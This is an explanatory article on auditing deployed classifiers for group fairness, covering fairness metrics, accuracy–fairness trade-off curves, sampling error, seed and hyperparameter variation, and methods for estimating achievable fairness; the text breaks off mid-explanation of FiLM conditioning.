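# Auditing deployed classifiers for group fairness: judging mitigation methods against the achievable trade-off

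## What does a group fairness audit measure?

Group fairness auditing means checking whether an automated decision system produces different results for different groups of people, such as women and men. Most audited systems are classifiers, programs that learn from past cases how to sort new ones into categories. Banks use them to decide on loans, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and employers to screen applicants. An auditor takes a classifier's decisions for a set of people, separates the decisions by group, and calculates how much the groups differ.

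The calculation needs little more than a table of counts and some division, but the result is harder to interpret. A large difference between groups does not show whether the developers could have built an equally accurate classifier that treated the groups more evenly.

### Three gaps from one table

Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will default. A binary classifier $h$ takes an applicant's features $X$, such as income and loan amount, and returns 1 (predicted to repay, so the bank approves the loan) or 0 (predicted to default, so the bank refuses). The true outcome $Y$ is 1 for applicants who repay and 0 for those who default. The auditor compares outcomes across groups defined by a sensitive attribute $A$, such as sex or race. The auditor needs access to $A$, whether or not the classifier has it. Accuracy is the share of applicants for whom $h(X)$ equals $Y$.

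Here are invented counts for 200 applicants:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants who repay | 80 | 50 |
| Repayers the bank approves | 72 | 40 |
| Applicants who default | 20 | 50 |
| Defaulters the bank approves | 6 | 5 |

The classifier correctly classifies 72 repayers and 14 defaulters in group 0, and 40 repayers and 45 defaulters in group 1. That makes 171 correct predictions out of 200, an accuracy of 0.855.

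A fairness violation is a number from 0 to 1 that says how far a classifier departs from a chosen group criterion. *FairRF* (2026), a paper on software fairness, lists three criteria as the most widely adopted, and Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, give a formula for the violation of each. The demographic parity gap compares the share of each group that the classifier marks positive:

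$$\Phi_{DP}(h) = |P(h(X)=1 \mid A=1) - P(h(X)=1 \mid A=0)|$$

The bank approves 78 of 100 applicants in group 0 and 45 of 100 in group 1, so the gap is 0.33.

The equal opportunity gap leaves the defaulters out and compares true positive rates, which here means the share of repayers who get a loan:

$$\Phi_{EOP}(h) = |P(h(X)=1 \mid A=1, Y=1) - P(h(X)=1 \mid A=0, Y=1)|$$

The rates are 72/80 = 0.90 and 40/50 = 0.80, and the gap is 0.10.

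The equalized odds gap brings the defaulters back in. It averages the true positive rate difference with the difference in false positive rates, the share of defaulters who get a loan anyway:

$$\Phi_{EO}(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} |P(h(X)=1 \mid A=1, Y=y) - P(h(X)=1 \mid A=0, Y=y)|$$

The false positive rates are 6/20 = 0.30 and 5/50 = 0.10, so this gap is ½(0.10 + 0.20) = 0.15.

These numbers depend on small choices in the definitions. If the bank had coded default, rather than repayment, as 1, the "true positives" would be the defaulters it caught, and the equal opportunity gap would be 0.20 rather than 0.10. Leaving out the absolute values can also hide a gap. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) defines the equalized odds comparison as an average of signed differences. If one group had a higher true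 positive rate than the other and a false positive rate that was lower by the same amount, the differences would cancel and the measured gap would be zero.

The first gap is much larger than the other two because demographic parity depends on how common repayment is in each group, and equalized odds does not. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) relies on this distinction. A group's approval rate is the true positive rate times the share who repay, plus the false positive rate times the share who default. If the bank approved 90% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in group 1, as it does in group 0, the equalized odds gap would vanish, but group 1's approval rate would still be only 0.60, against 0.78 for group 0.

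*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity partly because of two objections to demographic parity. First, a bank can satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Second, where repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even a perfect classifier. In the table, a bank that foresaw every outcome would approve 80 people in group 0 and 50 in group 1, a gap of 0.30. Both objections are sound, but an auditor can compute demographic parity without knowing who repaid. Of the three metrics, it is also the closest to what US discrimination cases usually measure, the difference in selection rates.

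Wilms and Heitz (2026) note in *Fairness vs Performance* that most fairness criteria cannot hold together, so an auditor has to choose among them, and the choice is philosophical as well as mathematical. All three gaps depend only on the joint distribution of prediction, outcome and group, and Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious". Two banks can have identical tables for entirely different reasons, one that most people would consider innocent and one that they would not, and no calculation on the table can distinguish the two cases. The gaps also don't measure whether a bank treated two similar individuals alike.

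### Reducing a gap

Mitigation methods aim to reduce a fairness violation, and researchers group them by where they intervene. Pre-processing methods change the training data, for instance by giving more weight to under-represented cases. In-processing methods change the training objective, typically by adding a penalty that grows with the fairness violation, which narrows the gap but makes the model fit the data less closely. Post-processing methods adjust the trained model's outputs without changing the model, for example by setting a different approval cut-off for each group. In-processing has drawn the most research. Of the 341 publications in the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), 212 used in-processing, 123 used pre-processing and 56 used post-processing, with some using more than one.

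Mitigation often reduces accuracy. If the bank lowers its cut-off for group 1 until the approval rates match, it will approve more people who default. Suppose a method brings the demographic parity gap from 0.33 to 0.20 and the accuracy from 0.855 to 0.83. To judge whether this result is excellent or poor, the auditor also needs to know which combinations of gap and accuracy were achievable.

### The trade-off curve

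The trade-off curve supplies the missing standard. Fix a model class $\mathcal{H}$, the set of classifiers among which the auditor looks for a better one, such as all neural networks of one architecture. Fix an accuracy threshold $\psi$, the minimum accuracy the bank will put up with. Taufiq and colleagues define the curve as the smallest fairness violation that any model in the class achieves while meeting the threshold:

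$$\tau^*(\psi) = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \Phi(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{acc}(h) \geq \psi$$

Both $\Phi(h)$ and $\mathrm{acc}(h)$ are values for the whole population, not for a sample of applicants. Taufiq and colleagues set the curve to 1 by convention where no model in the class reaches the threshold.

The curve cannot fall as $\psi$ increases. Every model with an accuracy of at least 0.90 also has an accuracy of at least 0.85, so raising the threshold can only remove models from the set, and the minimum over the remaining models cannot be lower.

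We can work out the curve for the invented bank by hand if we treat the 200 applicants as the entire population and let the model class contain every possible rule, including rules that foresee who will repay. The perfect rule has an accuracy of 1 and a demographic parity gap of 0.30. Each deliberate mistake, either refusing a repayer in group 0 or approving a defaulter in group 1, lowers accuracy by 0.005 and narrows the gap by 0.01. After 30 mistakes, the gap is zero and the accuracy is 0.85. The curve is therefore zero up to an accuracy threshold of 0.85 and rises linearly to 0.30 at a threshold of 1. The bank's actual classifier has an accuracy of 0.855, where the curve is at 0.01. It makes 29 mistakes, as many as the best rule at that threshold, but its gap is 0.33.

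That comparison is unfair to the bank, since nobody can foresee who will repay, but it shows how much the result depends on the model class. Among simple models that use only income and loan amount, the smallest gap at an accuracy of 0.855 might be 0.15, or it might be 0.33, in which case the bank could not have achieved a smaller gap at that accuracy with such a model. Widening the class can lower the curve but never raise it, by the same argument about longer and shorter lists. Researchers choose very different classes. Taufiq and colleagues use models that developers train by gradient-based methods, such as neural networks, whereas Wilms and Heitz consider all possible decision rules on the given features, including rules that use the sensitive attribute. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, let the analyst narrow the class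 to fit outside constraints, such as a cap on how many people a programme can admit.

The curve depends just as much on the population. If 65 of 100 applicants in each group repaid, the perfect rule would approve equal shares and the hand-drawn curve would be zero everywhere. Taufiq and colleagues imagine two crime datasets, one from a community where crime rates are the same across racial groups and one from a community where history has made them unequal. Predicting crime at equal rates across racial groups reduces accuracy more in the second, which is why they reject a single fixed limit on fairness violations. The curve also depends on the fairness criterion. The perfect rule has no gap under equal opportunity or equalized odds, so any trade-off a real bank faces on those criteria comes from the limits of its predictions.

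A model is suboptimal when another model in the class is at least as accurate and has a smaller fairness violation in the population. On a chart with accuracy along the bottom and fairness violation up the side, a suboptimal model sits above the trade-off curve. Whether a model is suboptimal depends on the model class, the fairness criterion and the population, so a model can be suboptimal for demographic parity but not for equalized odds.

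This definition has a weakness because it counts only overall accuracy. Suppose a rival classifier got 95 applicants right in group 0 and 76 in group 1. It would match the bank's total of 171 correct answers but serve group 1 worse, since the bank's classifier gets 85 right in that group. If the rival's gap were smaller, the bank's model would still count as suboptimal. Auerbach and colleagues avoid this by requiring the rival to be more accurate for each group separately.

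### Disparity, better model, acceptability

The gaps show only whether a disparity exists, not whether a better model exists or whether the disparity is acceptable, though auditors often confuse these three questions. A bank with a gap of 0.33 may have no better model available, and a bank with a gap of 0.03 may have passed over one with a gap of 0.01.

US disparate impact law covers neutral-looking policies that burden one group more than another, and a case under it proceeds in stages. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, illustrate these stages with a rejected loan applicant. The applicant first shows that approval rates differ by gender. The lender may reply that its scoring model serves a legitimate business purpose, such as predicting default reasonably well. The applicant can then defeat that reply by producing a less discriminatory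 alternative, which is another policy that serves the same purpose with less disparate impact. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines such an alternative mathematically as one that is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and strictly better in one of these respects. This is close to the definition of a suboptimal model but not identical to it, and a statistical finding does not amount to a legal one.

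Whether a classifier's gap is acceptable can also change while the classifier stays the same. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer lending, published a rule that removed disparate impact from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. A bank with the counts in the table had a demographic parity gap of 0.33 both before and after that date. Mondaq notes that lenders remain liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The rule is now before a court in Massachusetts, where two organisations filed suit in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

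A gap that no available model could reduce might still be morally unacceptable. The remedy might then be to accept lower accuracy or to stop using a classifier for the decision.

### Which data, and how sure

The discussion so far has treated the population as known. In practice an auditor has a finite dataset, and how the auditor divides it among different uses matters a great deal.

Training data are the cases from which the model learns. They cannot be used to judge it, because a flexible enough model can memorise them. In an extreme example from Laufer and colleagues, a rule approves exactly the known repayers in one dataset and everybody in a second. It has perfect accuracy on the first and no disparity on the second, but no bank could use it. Developers and auditors therefore hold some data back. Test data are held-out cases on which they measure a finished model's accuracy and gaps.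 Calibration data, in the method of Taufiq and colleagues, are held-out labelled cases from which the auditor computes the permissible range, a confidence interval for the trade-off curve. Many projects also keep a validation set for choosing settings during development; *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) gives 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing as an example. Data used for one of these purposes are unavailable for the others, and Taufiq and colleagues list the need for separate training and calibration sets as a limitation of their method.

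Using held-out data removes the problem of memorising, but chance still affects the measured gaps. A different 200 applicants would have produced somewhat different gaps because of what statisticians call sampling error. A confidence interval allows for this error by putting a range around the measured value. If the 200 applicants were a random sample from a larger population, the usual textbook approximation would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.81 to 0.90 for the classifier's accuracy.

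The 95% describes the procedure, not any one interval it produces. If many auditors each drew a fresh sample from the same population and used the same procedure, at least 95% of their intervals would, in the long run, contain the true value. For the trade-off curve, Taufiq and colleagues state this guarantee as a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ over different draws of the calibration data, with $\alpha = 0.05$ for 95%. An auditor who computes 40 intervals should therefore be prepared for a couple to miss the true value. An interval can also meet the guarantee and be too wide to be useful, as the interval from 0 to 1 is, because it contains every possible fairness violation.

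The promise also covers only random sampling error. If the sample comes from the wrong population, a larger sample gives a narrower interval around the wrong number. Lending is prone to this, since a bank may learn about repayment only from the people it approved. The table at the start shows that the bank refused 22 people in group 0, of whom 14 would have defaulted and 8 would have repaid. A real bank would know that it had refused 22 people, but often not how many of them would have repaid.

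## Why can one evaluation split mislead?

Taufiq and colleagues show the effect of sampling error with COMPAS, a dataset on 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The task is to predict which defendants will reoffend, and the sensitive attribute is race (African American or not). They trained one network whose balance between accuracy and fairness a user can adjust after training, so it gives a curve of fairness violations at different accuracies. They randomly split 2,000 held-out records into two subsets and plotted the network's curve on each.

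Both curves come from the same network, so any difference between them is due to the choice of records. One shows a larger fairness violation than the other at accuracies from 0.62 to 0.66. An auditor who received these curves from two vendors could easily conclude that one vendor's method was worse.

They also trained another network of the same design but stopped after 20 passes through the training data, whereas full training allows up to 1,000. Its curve on all 2,000 records also shows larger violations, this time because the network is worse. The permissible range, explained in the next section, contains both curves from the fully trained network and lies below the curve from the undertrained one.

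An auditor cannot tell from one random split how often chance produces a false alarm like this. That requires knowing how large sampling error usually is.

### The size of the error

Suppose an auditor has 300 people in each group, and a classifier selects 45% of one group and 35% of the other. The demographic parity gap is 0.10. The standard error measures how widely the gaps from different samples typically spread around the true value. With selection rates $p_0$ and $p_1$ in groups of size $n_0$ and $n_1$, it is

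$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{300} + \frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{300}} \approx 0.04$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the measured gap, so here it runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that the measured difference follows a bell curve in large samples, which justifies this calculation. The auditor can be fairly confident that a gap exists but cannot tell whether it is trivial or severe.

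Comparing two splits is less precise, because each has its own sampling error. If the auditor measured the same classifier on two separate samples of 600 people, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.056. About one time in twenty, the two measurements would differ by more than 0.11, which is larger than the gap itself.

For the invented bank in the previous section, with 100 applicants per group, the demographic parity gap of 0.33 has an interval of about 0.20 to 0.46. The equal opportunity gap of 0.10 is computed from only 80 repayers in one group and 50 in the other. Its interval is about −0.03 to 0.23, so the auditor cannot rule out that the bank treats repayers in both groups alike.

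Accuracy is much steadier than the gap because it is computed over everyone. An accuracy of 0.855 on 600 people has a standard error of 0.014, about a third of the gap's standard error. The size of the smaller group also limits how reliable the gap can be. If 570 of the 600 people belonged to one group and 30 to the other, the standard error of the gap would rise from 0.04 to 0.09.

The bell curve becomes a poor approximation when groups are very small. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, count the possible tables of correct and incorrect predictions for a group of $n$ people. For ten people there are only 286, and in 11 of them the true positive rate is undefined because nobody had a positive outcome. Adding one person can change a rate sharply. They instead compare the small group's score with the scores that a reference group's error rates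 would produce in a sample of the same size. For example, if the reference group has an accuracy of 0.75, a score of 0.80 among 100 people is higher than about 90% of the results that chance alone would give, which is not unusual enough to count as a real difference.

Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian calculation when any of the four counts (selected and rejected, inside and outside the group) falls below 30. They also work out when a group is too small for any test to help. If a classifier rejects half of all people, it must reject at least nine members of a group of ten before the test detects a disadvantage. If it rejects 90% of all people, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, even if the classifier rejects everyone in it.

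Even a large dataset can contain few people from a particular group. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) examines classifiers that predict people's occupations. The gender gap in true positive rates for surgeons had the same direction in most samples but reversed in some of the smaller ones, which had 10,000 or 20,000 records. With 10,000 records, the classifier labelled only 41 people in the test data as surgeons.

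Very large groups create the opposite problem. With a million people in each, a gap of 0.002 would be statistically significant, but hardly anyone would think it worth retraining a classifier to remove it. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) makes the related point that precise estimates are not a rule for deciding what to do.

### Why small gaps look larger than they are

The demographic parity gap is an absolute value, so it cannot be negative. Suppose the classifier selects exactly 40% of both groups in the population, and the auditor again samples 300 people from each. The signed difference in selection rates will be above zero in some samples and below it in others, and will average zero. The absolute difference will average

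$$SE \times \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.04 \times 0.8 \approx 0.03$$

A classifier with no true gap between groups therefore appears to have one of about 0.03. If the auditor's tolerance were 0.05, it would fail about one audit in five.

The bias in the measured gap shrinks as the true gap grows. A true gap of 0.02 gives an average measurement of about 0.036, while a true gap of 0.10 gives 0.10. This makes mitigation methods harder to judge, because the bias is largest when a method has worked best. A method that completely removed a gap of 0.10 would still appear to leave a gap of about 0.03.

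The problem grows when an auditor compares many groups and summarises their differences in one number. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found an upward bias in every such summary they examined, including the difference between the best and worst group. They also tested the bootstrap, a common way to get a confidence interval. It resamples the data many times with replacement, recalculates the measure each time and takes the middle 95% of the results. In one simulation, 100 groups of 50 people all had the same true performance. Over 1,000 repetitions, none of the ordinary bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups contained the true value of zero.

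The bootstrap fails here because resampling adds noise to the noise already in the data, and both look like differences between groups. Lum and colleagues derived a correction for both, which brought the coverage in that simulation to 99.7%. The correction also changed the conclusion on Adult, a US census dataset for predicting income that fairness researchers use heavily. For their classifier, which had 87.3% accuracy, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities in true positive rates by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

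With two groups, a simpler remedy is to calculate the interval for the signed difference, which can be positive or negative, and drop the sign only when reporting the size of the gap.

### Testing both methods on the same people

Testing both methods on the same data removes much of the error in comparing them. An unusual sample shifts both fairness gaps in the same direction, so the shift largely cancels when the auditor subtracts one gap from the other.

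Suppose two classifiers disagree about 6% of the people in each group, and their disagreements go equally often in either direction. The other 94% contribute nothing to the difference between the classifiers. With 300 people per group, the standard error of the difference between the two signed gaps is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06}{300} + \frac{0.06}{300}} = 0.02$$

With separate samples, the standard error of the difference between the two classifiers' gaps was 0.056, and the auditor would need about eight times as many people to bring it down to the 0.02 obtained by testing both classifiers on the same people. If the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, the interval for the difference is about 0.01 to 0.09 with paired testing and about −0.06 to 0.16 with separate samples. The second interval includes zero, so the auditor could not say which classifier has the smaller gap.

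*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) reports paired intervals of this kind. For each of five training runs, it resamples the same 1,000 test documents 10,000 times and calculates the change in the demographic parity gap each time. No legal article had an interval that excluded zero consistently across the runs. This is only weak evidence that the gap did not change, because the protected ethnic group had just 136 documents under one definition and 59 under another.

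The extreme case of a paired comparison is a model compared with itself. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the trained model, the records and the cut-off the same and varied the numerical settings used to run the model. Changing the arithmetic alone reversed no pass or fail verdicts in the tests they had specified in advance. Lower-precision formats, which can also round the model's weights and change the software that runs it, reversed some. One test used a language model with 24 billion parameters to predict employment status from census records. In a lower-precision format, the model selected 54% of people rather than 45%, and its demographic parity gap between the sexes fell from 0.0567 to 0.0417. With a tolerance of 0.05, this changed the verdict from fail to pass. When they held the number of people selected constant, the lower-precision version also failed.

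Their wider results suggest that such reversals happen mainly when the verdict was already close, meaning that its confidence interval contained the pass mark. For the smaller models, lower-precision formats changed 6 of the 17 close pass-fail verdicts and none of the other 43. They noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, but then fixed a rule in advance for the 24-billion-parameter model, where 2 of the 5 close verdicts changed and none of the other 15 did. An auditor who reports only "pass" for a gap of 0.0417 hides how easily the verdict could have been different.

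### Training the model again

Pairing removes much of the error that comes from the choice of test records, but it doesn't remove the variation that comes from training. The same method can produce different models from the same training data because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, and most researchers report results from one seed or a few.

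In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) measured how much the random seed affects fairness gaps in speech recognition. They adapted a speech model with six seeds and, for comparison, varied how strongly the model compresses the audio, a design choice that would be expected to matter. They defined the fairness gap as the difference in word error rate between the best-served and worst-served groups, divided by the overall error rate. In a balanced set of nine runs, with three seeds at each of three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression accounted for 8.3%.

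This was not true of every group comparison. Compression accounted for 87.5% of the variation for gender and 90.8% for age. The numbers are also specific to speech recognition and to adapting a finished model, and six seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread.

But for Black speakers, the worst-served group, the error rate varied by 4.68 percentage points across seeds, while the usual bootstrap interval for one run was only 1.76 points wide. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded their accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the bootstrap interval became nine times narrower, but the spread across seeds barely changed. A researcher with one run and a huge test set would therefore measure one model very precisely but learn little about what the method usually produces.

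Ordinary validation did not expose the problem either. On held-out recordings similar to the training data, the error rates of the six models differed by only 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a more varied collection, they differed by 8.57 points, and the model with the best validation score had the highest error rate. More training data reduced the effect. With 460 hours of speech, the seed caused more variation than compression in 23 of 30 comparisons, but with 960 hours it did so in only 6.

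Seeds don't always matter this much. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examined a post-processing method for early warning systems and found identical group results for gender and residency across 20 seeds. The method counts group members to determine which group to favour, so random choices in training can't change the direction of its correction. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), seeds caused little variation compared with the differences between methods, except on one dataset, which had only 400 test records.

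Variation across seeds counts as error when the auditor is judging a mitigation method, but not when the auditor is judging a single trained classifier. A bank uses one classifier, and if its gap in the population is small, customers are unaffected by whether another seed would have produced a larger one. A claim that a mitigation method works is about what will happen when the next person uses it, so testing that claim requires several training runs.

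### Settings and the best run

Developers also choose hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of the fairness penalty. When methods are compared under the same settings, one can do better simply because those settings suit it. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) avoids this by searching for the best settings separately for each method and dataset, which took more than 10,000 hours of computing on A100 chips. It criticises many earlier studies for keeping the core settings fixed. There seems to be no shortcut, because *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) found no hyperparameter choices that were consistently fair or unfair, and two well-known post-processing methods each did better on different benchmarks.

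In 2023, a large benchmark compared mitigation methods under one standard setting and concluded that HSIC offered the best trade-off. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reran the benchmark's seven in-processing methods on its seven tabular datasets, varying the seed, batch size, learning rate and network architecture. On Adult, two other methods matched or beat HSIC under some settings. With a large batch and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well failed to train properly, and two that had looked mediocre gave good fairness scores.

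How developers prepare the features may also matter. The method LAFTR did poorly on most datasets but well on COMPAS. Ganesh and colleagues suggest this is because the benchmark turned every category into a separate column, which gave LAFTR far more features to handle on the other datasets, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, LAFTR's poor record comes as much from the data preparation as from the method.

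With each method at its best settings, most of the apparent ranking disappeared. Several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on the German credit data. This comparison also has a weakness, because it keeps the best-scoring runs, and a run can score well by luck.

Luck alone can produce an apparent improvement when a team picks the best of many versions. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a classifier, all with a true gap of 0.10, and tests them on the same 600 people. If the difference between any two versions has a standard error of 0.02, as in the paired example, the smallest of the 20 measured gaps will be about 0.074 on average. The team could then report that it had cut the gap by a quarter when it had not reduced it at all. If it tested each version on a separate sample, the smallest gap would average about 0.026. This can happen without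 any intent to deceive if the team picks the version with the smallest gap and reports that gap from the same data. The team can avoid the problem by choosing a version on validation data and then measuring its gap once on test data that played no part in the choice.

Evaluation choices can lead to the same error. Zhang and Chu cite work in which a single model's fairness scores varied so much with design and evaluation decisions that somebody could "hack" the metric.

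### What repeated splits have shown

Researchers have known for years that a single split is risky, and many now repeat their experiments. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) follows a common design in software research. It applies each mitigation method 20 times, each time with a new random split into 70% training and 30% test data, and averages the results.

*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used 50 such splits. It applied 17 methods to eight prediction tasks with seven types of model, and measured the results with four fairness metrics and 11 performance metrics. The methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of the scenarios and significantly reduced performance in 53%. In 25%, both fairness and performance got worse. The best method beat the others in only 30% of scenarios, so a researcher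 who tested it on one or two tasks could have reached very different conclusions depending on the tasks chosen.

In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020) tested three mitigation methods on nine datasets with 100 splits each, keeping the type of classifier and its settings the same. Results varied widely between splits in nearly every experiment, and on many splits the mitigated classifier was less fair than the original. A method could succeed on one split and have no effect on another. The uncertainty in fairness was usually about ten times the uncertainty in accuracy.

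This poor record may also be partly due to how the methods were scored. Two of them aim at demographic parity and equalized odds, but most of the experiments scored them on criteria they were not designed to meet, such as whether positive predictions are equally reliable in both groups. That would explain why fairness did not improve on average, but not why the results varied so much from split to split.

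Agrawal and colleagues attribute part of the scatter to rare groups. They prove that one component of the variance is inversely proportional to a group's share of the population, and simulations with 20,000 artificial records showed the same pattern. They also found that in 12 of 27 combinations of method and dataset, applying a method only partially gave a fairer classifier on new data than applying it fully.

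### What cross-validation repairs

The 100 splits in that study came from cross-validation. In the ten-fold version, a researcher divides the data into ten parts, trains a model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test data once. Repeating the procedure with new divisions gives more splits.

Averaging results over several splits keeps one lucky or unlucky split from determining the result. Every record contributes, and the spread across splits shows how sensitive the method is to the choice of training data. If the researcher also changes the random seed each time, the average accounts for variation from the seed too.

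However, cross-validation can make the upward bias worse. With 600 people, each of the ten parts has about 30 people from each group. At that size, a perfectly even classifier shows an absolute gap of about 0.10 on average, and averaging the ten gaps doesn't reduce this. The researcher should instead average the signed differences, or combine the predictions from all ten parts before calculating the gap.

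Cross-validation also doesn't protect against choosing the best of many versions. If a team cross-validates 20 settings and reports the lowest score, that score is still too optimistic. The team needs an outer layer of test data not used in the selection. Cross-validation also trains a new model for every split, so it measures the training procedure rather than the particular classifier a bank has deployed.

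The most important limit is that cross-validation adds no people. Two random test sets that each contain 30% of a dataset will share, on average, 30% of their members, and the matching training sets will share 70%. The results from 50 splits are therefore not independent, but Chen and colleagues used a significance test that assumes they are. With 5,000 splits, almost any difference would become statistically significant, without adding information about the population. There are valid ways to combine p-values from repeated splits, and one of the direct tests for a better model uses them. But for a fixed classifier with 300 people in each group, the gap remains uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction, however often the auditor reshuffles the data.

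## How is the range of achievable fairness violations computed?

At each accuracy threshold, the trade-off curve should lie between the upper and lower ends of the permissible range. To compute this range, Taufiq and colleagues first train one network, the reference model, whose balance between accuracy and fairness they can adjust after training. They then use calibration data to work out how far the trade-off curve could be from that network's results. The upper end is much more secure than the lower end, because finding one model with a given fairness violation proves that the violation is achievable, but no amount of testing models can rule out a smaller one.

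### The training loss

A network learns by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a small change in each of the network's parameters would change a number called the loss, moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true outcome. For an applicant who repaid, the loss is 0.11 if the network gave repayment a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave a probability of 0.1.

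Gradient descent cannot reduce the demographic parity gap if the gap is simply added to this loss, because the gap depends on yes-or-no decisions. A small change in the parameters shifts every applicant's score a little but usually moves nobody across the cut-off, so the gap stays the same. When somebody does cross, the gap jumps. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives no direction in which to move the parameters.

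Taufiq and colleagues replace each decision with a smooth score. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns the network's raw score $z$ into a number between 0 and 1 that changes gradually. For demographic parity, the smooth version of the gap is the difference between the groups' average scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{fair}(h_\theta) = |E[\sigma(h_\theta(X)) \mid A=1] - E[\sigma(h_\theta(X)) \mid A=0]|$$

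Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. For equal opportunity, the averages cover only people with a positive outcome. The full training loss adds this term to the cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda(\theta) = E[\text{cross-entropy}] + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{fair}(h_\theta)$$

When the fairness weight $\lambda$ is zero, training optimizes only accuracy. Increasing $\lambda$ trades more accuracy for a smaller smooth gap.

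The real gap can be large even when the smooth gap is small. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, call the difference between the two the "surrogate-fairness gap" and show that it tends to be larger when the smooth function has no upper or lower limit. Suppose a developer skips the sigmoid and averages raw scores, and the classifier approves applicants who score above zero. Group 0 has nine applicants who score −1 and one who scores 9. Group 1 has nine who score 1 and one who scores −9. Both groups average zero, so the smooth gap is zero, but the classifier approves 10% of group 0 and 90% of group 1. With the sigmoid, the smooth gap is 0.32, which is closer to the real gap of 0.80 but still far below it.

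Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, show that the approximation is good when every smooth score is close to 0 or 1. If every score is within $\gamma$ of 0 or 1, each group's average is off by at most $\gamma$, and the gap by at most $2\gamma$. (Their theorem gives a limit of $\gamma$ for the gap, but in the example above $\gamma$ is 0.27 and the error is 0.48.) They also object to fairness weights in general, because a developer who wants a particular gap has to try many weights to find it, and recommend a hard limit on the smooth gap instead. That objection matters less for an auditor who wants the whole curve, because drawing it requires models at many weights anyway.

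The smooth gap is also used only during training. Taufiq and colleagues measure the real accuracy and the real gap on calibration data, so a poor approximation can make the reference model worse but cannot cause them to understate its gap.

### One network for every weight

One way to get a curve is to train a separate network at each of many weights. Taufiq and colleagues trained 40 networks this way at roughly 100 minutes each, or about 67 hours in total.

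They avoid most of this work with a technique from *You Only Train Once* (Dosovitskiy and Djolonga), which trains a single model on a distribution of losses. One of its first uses was image compression, where developers had often trained a separate network for each balance between file size and image quality, as *Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training* (Dosovitskiy, 2020) explains. *Training Over a Distribution of Hyperparameters for Enhanced Performance and Adaptability* (2024) applies the same idea to classifiers for data in which one outcome is rare.

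For fairness, the network takes the weight as an extra input alongside the applicant's features. Training proceeds in batches, small groups of records. For each batch, the program draws a weight at random, feeds it to the network, uses the same weight in the loss, and updates the parameters. Over many batches, this minimises the average loss across all weights:

$$\min_\theta \; E_{\lambda \sim P}\big[\, E[\text{cross-entropy of } h_\theta(X,\lambda)] + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{fair}(h_\theta(\cdot,\lambda)) \,\big]$$

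Taufiq and colleagues draw the weights between 0.000001 and 10 on a logarithmic scale, so each of the seven tenfold ranges in that interval gets a seventh of the batches. A uniform draw would have put 90% of the batches above a weight of 1 and left few to train the network at the accurate end of the curve.

The weight affects the network through feature-wise linear modulation, a technique from *FiLM* (2017), which used it to answer questions about images. Two small auxiliary networks read the weight. One produces a multiplier $s_k$ and the other an offset $m_k$ for each internal value $f_k$ in a chosen layer, and the layer passes on the adjusted value:

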